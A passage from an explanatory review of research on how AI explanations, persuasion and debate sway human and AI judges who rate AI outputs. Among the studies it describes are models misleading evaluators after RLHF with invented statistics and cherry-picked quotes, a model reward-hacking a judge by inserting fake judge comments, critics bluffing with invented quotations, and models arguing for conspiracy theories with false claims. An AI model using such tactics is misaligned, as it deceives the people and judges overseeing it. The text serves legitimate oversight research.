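Even that false-alarm rate would be a problem if the AI were usually right. If it got 100 of 1,000 scores wrong, experts like these would object to 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the right ones, so two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

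Experts who missed a planted error usually did not adopt it. The experts changed their own score in 21% of the 312 ratings that involved a planted error. According to Dong and colleagues, 17% of those changes moved toward the planted score, which would be about 11 ratings. But the experts were also reluctant to change their scores when the AI was right, and did so in 17% of cases.

Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. Some of this improvement could have come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without the AI. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

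All twelve experts received the warning to verify, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have caught without it. Lay raters would probably do worse than the 44%, because the researchers excluded errors that required outside knowledge to spot. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the video's explanation as essentially correct, but the AI identified the mistake. The experts would probably have missed a similar mistake by the AI.

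### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a false verdict does more harm when it comes with an explanation. In the experiment, 589 people rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw feedback from GPT-3, an early language model, and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label of "true" or "false", and the other also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong.

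A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can add to the harm of a wrong verdict, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see the label alone or with the explanation.

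Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This does not establish that deceptive explanations are more convincing, because if people's first ratings were mostly right, deceptive explanations could change them by more. For example, someone who first gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

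Explanations that would not have supported the AI's verdict even if true were less effective at making people believe false headlines (by 0.35 points, p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for true headlines. A lay rater can sometimes see that a reason is irrelevant without knowing whether it is true.

Among people who saw deceptive explanations, those who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines slightly more than those who said they knew less. But people rated their own knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

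An earlier version of the study, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also covered trivia, and one of its printed examples has the wrong reference label. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed that explanation became better informed. The mistake shows that researchers can get facts wrong too, though it does not affect the results for headlines.

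### Dialogues that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They then chatted for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to talk them out of the belief. Other participants discussed a neutral topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the neutral conversations in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and a follow-up two months later.

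A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. *Science* issued an expression of concern because the researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%.

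A method that corrects false beliefs could presumably also create them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale and, when the AI argued for the theory, what share of its claims a fact-checking model rated false.

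| AI model | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

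With the first two versions of GPT-4o, the effects in the two directions did not differ significantly. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 in the first experiment) and said it gave them more new information. They considered it no more biased than the AI that argued against the theory. A company that asked its raters whether a briefing was informative and fair would therefore not have learned that it was misleading them.

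The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it, even though the researchers had instructed it to raise belief. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, but the comparison shows that models of similar ability can differ greatly in whether they will mislead people on request.

Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely reduced its ability to correct them. Part of the drop in promotion came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard version's. In the most accurate quarter of the standard version's conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in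 the rest. This fits the mathematics of Bayesian persuasion, in which a briefer can win approval without making false statements.

People who had come to believe a theory more strongly could later be persuaded to believe it less. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

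### How much the number of claims matters

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers had an AI rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

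The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence. They then moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. Across eight such instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval was wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions to compare.

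The models were also less accurate when they made more claims. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups overall, the models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average set-up.

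The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. People apparently responded to the amount of information without being able to tell how good it was. A rater with ten minutes for a comparison, as WebGPT's raters had, would have less than half a minute to check each claim in a 22-claim briefing, even without reading the answers.

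A short briefing is not necessarily safer. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) revisited AI conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs, removing one feature at a time. Neither roughly halving the length of the AI's replies nor replacing the conversation with a single message tailored to the person substantially reduced the effect. It fell substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts and arguments. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations about politics 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The results may differ because a tailored message can address a person's own reasons, or because political opinions depend less on particular facts than conspiracy beliefs do.

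The way an argument is presented can also matter. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, altering one side's arguments to appeal to known biases moved the verdicts of 369 judges 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whichever side was right.

### From the public to paid raters

The participants in these experiments were mostly people who do paid tasks online, much like the crowd-workers who rate AI answers. But they reported how strongly they believed something, while a rater usually has to choose between labels. A change in a rater's belief changes the label only if the belief crosses the threshold between two labels.

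Measuring belief on a scale can make an effect look larger than it would be in rating work. In the first experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points, but most participants still thought their conspiracy theory was more likely true than false. After the conversation, 27.4% were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% after a neutral conversation. If participants had labelled the theory true or false, about a quarter of the labels would have changed.

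Raters who start out unsure would change their labels more easily. The people who heard arguments for and against a conspiracy theory started at about 55 on average, so a 12-point fall is enough to turn "probably true" into "probably false". A lay rater judging an unfamiliar medical answer is probably more like them than like a committed believer.

Experience with AI could make raters harder to mislead. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, frequent users of AI changed their views less than other people, while those who trusted AI changed theirs more. Raters work with AI every day, but it's unclear whether that makes them more or less trusting. These are only correlations, so they don't show that more practice with AI would help a given rater.

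Unlike the public, a company can test its raters. It could plant known errors in the briefings, as Dong and colleagues did in the AI's scores, and measure how many the raters catch. Some of the errors would have to take expert knowledge to notice, because otherwise the test would measure only how carefully the raters read.

### Warnings, first verdicts and checkable quotations

The easiest safeguard is to warn raters. In *Just the Facts*, 132 people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The AI reduced their belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it did for the 333 people who were not warned. The researchers chose group sizes large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction. Jain and colleagues also warned their raters that the AI's information might be misleading, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts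 still made errors by following it.

Neither result shows whether warnings work against deception. The AI in *Just the Facts* was arguing for the truth, so a warning that made people resist it would have done harm. A useful warning would make raters more sceptical of bad information without making them doubt good information. Testing that requires giving both honest and misleading briefings to people with and without the warning, which none of these experiments did.

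Asking raters for a verdict before they see any advice makes them think for themselves at least once. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, participants all rated each headline first but still moved toward the AI's wrong labels. The experts who rated teaching videos moved much less, but they also had more relevant experience and a warning. Both experiments asked everyone for a first verdict, so they can't show how much difference asking for one made.

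Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did make such a comparison. It tested three ways of limiting people's access to an AI's advice about healthy food. All three forced people to rely more on their own reasoning and significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI. People found them more demanding, which matters for raters who judge hundreds of answers.

Even if giving a first verdict doesn't change what raters do next, a company could keep their verdicts from before and after the briefing and send an answer to a specialist whenever the briefing changed a rater's mind. This would miss cases in which the rater was wrong from the start and the briefing confirmed the mistake.

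Quotations that raters can check against the source should prevent outright invention. In the closest test, telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made its arguments for conspiracy theories much less persuasive, but they still had some effect. Verified quotations could probably still mislead raters in the same way. Raters also have to do the checking. The experts in *EduPanel* could check every planted error against the video but still missed more than half.

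In a debate, an opposing AI could supply what selected quotations leave out. The second AI's success in undoing the first one's work is limited evidence for this, because the researchers had told people that the first AI had misled them. A debate judge hears two AIs accuse each other of being wrong and has to work out which one to believe.

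## Training runs that reward winning a judge's verdict

In most experiments so far, the raters' verdicts did not change the AI that informed them, but in training they do. If developers reward the AI for winning verdicts, any behavior that wins them becomes more common, including tricks that were too rare to matter in earlier experiments.

### Why training favours the more persuasive style

Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and it can explain them in two styles. The cautious style mentions doubts and the confident style leaves them out. In this invented example, raters judge 100 answers in each style:

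| Style | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Confident | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 | 70 |

An experiment that measured only accuracy would find no difference between the styles. But if raters approve a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{approval} = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

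Training rewards approval, which goes up when raters accept more wrong answers. Suppose each round of training scales each style's share of answers in proportion to its approval rate. If the AI starts by using both styles equally, it will use the confident one 58% of the time after one round and 97% after ten. Raters will still judge 70% of answers correctly, but by then they will approve nearly 25 of every 50 wrong answers, up from 20.

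The AI may then find a third style, which supports every answer with invented statistics. Say raters approve 48 of the 50 right answers and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Only 58 of their 100 verdicts are correct, but training favours this style because it wins 88 approvals. The style also weakens the reward for being right, because a right answer is only 16 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one, compared with 40 points in the other two styles.

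In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment demonstrated this kind of selection without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker AI judge scored them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a developer drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping the solution ranked r from the bottom in a pool of N is

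$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

so the judge's favourite of the 50 has a 2% chance with one draw and a 33% chance with 20.

On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but made the chosen solution less likely to be correct. This drop in correctness disappeared when the judge also read a critique of each solution. Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. Even without critiques, selection improved accuracy on logic puzzles by about 20 points. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, and this method can't reveal tricks that a model would discover only through training.

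### Human evaluators after ordinary RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model with RLHF affects the people who judge its outputs. They had human evaluators judge outputs from small language models (about 7 billion parameters each) before and after the training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

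The researchers computed the training rewards automatically rather than collecting them from the evaluators. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

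| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. Lower effort does not explain the higher approval, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests.

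The models had become better at supplying misleading evidence. In the reading task, they invented more convincing statistics and picked quotations from the passage that seemed to support wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs increased much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. The models are obsolete, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. The evaluators also had no critic or independent adviser, so the experiment did not test whether such help would reduce the problem.

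### Training debaters and consultants

An opponent who exposes a misleading argument might remove its advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that selecting more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas selecting more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this by training one copy of Llama 3 8B to win debates and another to persuade the judge as a lone consultant. The task was to answer questions about stories that the judge could not see. The judge was an AI, GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier experiments.

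Across 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before training (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultancy training produced no similar gain in accuracy, although the judge sided with the trained consultant more often. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, a barely significant change, and began to repeat itself.

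The researchers also tried a second AI judge, GPT-4o, which they had not trained. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned to exploit weaknesses peculiar to the original judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether replies mattered, which was not possible in the experiments with human judges. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read separate arguments from two consultants on opposite sides, and 77% after a debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers. Debates with only one turn each, where neither side could reply, worked as well as those with two.

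### When a critic improves an AI judge's labels

A judge that can already see all the material needs a different kind of help from one that lacks facts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judge was an AI that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger AI wrote the answer, and another copy of that AI acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. In the baseline, the AI that wrote the answer defended it without a critic. The researchers measured the quality of the labels that training would use, but did not train any models.

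Debate improved macro F1 (the average of the judge's scores on right and wrong answers) in three of five pairings of a stronger AI with a weaker judge. The gains were 14.0 points for one pair of Qwen models, 14.0 for a Gemini pair and 15.7 for a Claude pair. The other two pairings showed no significant change. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's objection. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effect of the critic's accuracy from that of the judge's checking, or to rule out a difference in general ability.

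Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, which is consistent with the one-turn debates in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and shows that debate's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. With one pair of models, the judge's macro F1 was 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after one AI defended its own answer. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate had only undone the harm of the one-sided defence.

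The judge may also follow a critic that is wrong. For the Qwen pair that benefited on programming, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap must arise because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, even though they had told it to verify the answer independently. That would be dangerous in training, because a critic could learn to win with false objections.

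### Debate training in mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is training like RLHF but with an AI judge in place of human raters, and reward hacking means getting higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

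In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers collected eight verdicts from the judge and used the favourable share as the reward, r. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so it rose with the share of verdicts against the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

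The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It declared problems flawed, adopted an authoritative tone and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

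Debate training kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

A 2-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate. To keep peak accuracy in the baseline, developers would have had to stop training at the right moment, which is hard to identify when nobody knows the right answers.

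Instructions to be honest did not make the critic an honest adviser when its reward depended on winning. Some versions of the instructions said that its primary duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded and frequently quibbled about the wording of a problem.

The researchers also had to limit the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote much longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards verbose arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

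They also created a weaker judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff and to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate, though it had not helped with the stronger judge. Replies may therefore matter more for judges who can't work out the answer themselves, as lay raters often can't.

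In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues tried to train an honest critic by rewarding it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Even with the right answers available, the critic improved only slowly. It learned to identify right and wrong solutions fairly well when they rewarded it for that directly, so its trouble was in convincing the judge.

One alternative they tried resembles everyday RLHF. They showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose the flaws in a wrong one. The model exploited the judge faster than in the baseline.

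### Better answers from a less reliable judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge and compared the results with a baseline without a critic. The model's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The two experiments differ in several such ways, so comparing them does not show which feature protects the judge.

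The formulas at the beginning of this section explain how answers can improve as the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack everything, and the rates fall to 40% and 5%. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the judge's accuracy drops from 75% to 67.5%. But the judge is still 35 percentage points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, so training still favours right answers.

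A company could therefore get a better model from labels that it should not trust as measurements. If it used the same judge to decide whether the new model was ready to release, the judge would reject most of the correct answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, correct answers would no longer earn more reward than wrong ones.

### How far AI judges can stand in for briefed people

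All of these debate-training experiments used AI judges. Only Wen and colleagues measured the effect of training on human judges, and they did not test debate.

AI judges share an important weakness with people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models that can interpret images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The 180 questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that AI models often get wrong. The researchers kept each answer the same and varied only the explanation beside it.

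| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The judges became more willing to accept answers of both kinds, but their ability to tell them apart did not clearly change. Average accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change. The switch from the cautious style to the confident one produced the same pattern. A model trained to satisfy these judges would gain by adding plausible explanations, even if its answers got no better.

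When a judge had labelled a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic text that gave no specific support. Two of the newer models rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations (2 to 6 points more for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points more for GPT-5.6 Luna), but explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so it is unclear whether people would have been misled as often.

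People and AI judges may also fall for different tricks. A human rater would probably notice a solution that included fake comments attributed to the judge. But a person with three minutes may miss a misleading quotation that an AI judge could check against the whole passage. A word limit that protects an AI judge from verbose critics might be too strict or too loose for people.

The AI judges in the mathematics experiments could solve many of the problems themselves, and their mistakes also differed from the common misconceptions of lay raters, so debate may affect the two groups differently. Carro and colleagues found that untrained debates made people more accurate but in most settings brought AI judges no comparable gain. An AI judge from the same family as the debaters may also share their blind spots.

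Still, tricks learned on an automatic judge can also work on people. Wen and colleagues trained their models only against reward models and simple program tests, yet the models' outputs misled human evaluators who had played no part in the training. Some tricks used by Arnesen and colleagues' consultants carried over poorly from one judge to another, so developers have to check each case.

Developers could save copies of a model at intervals during training and have briefed raters judge each copy's answers to questions whose correct answers are known. The raters would need to be new to those questions, and the developers would have to track approval of right and wrong answers separately.
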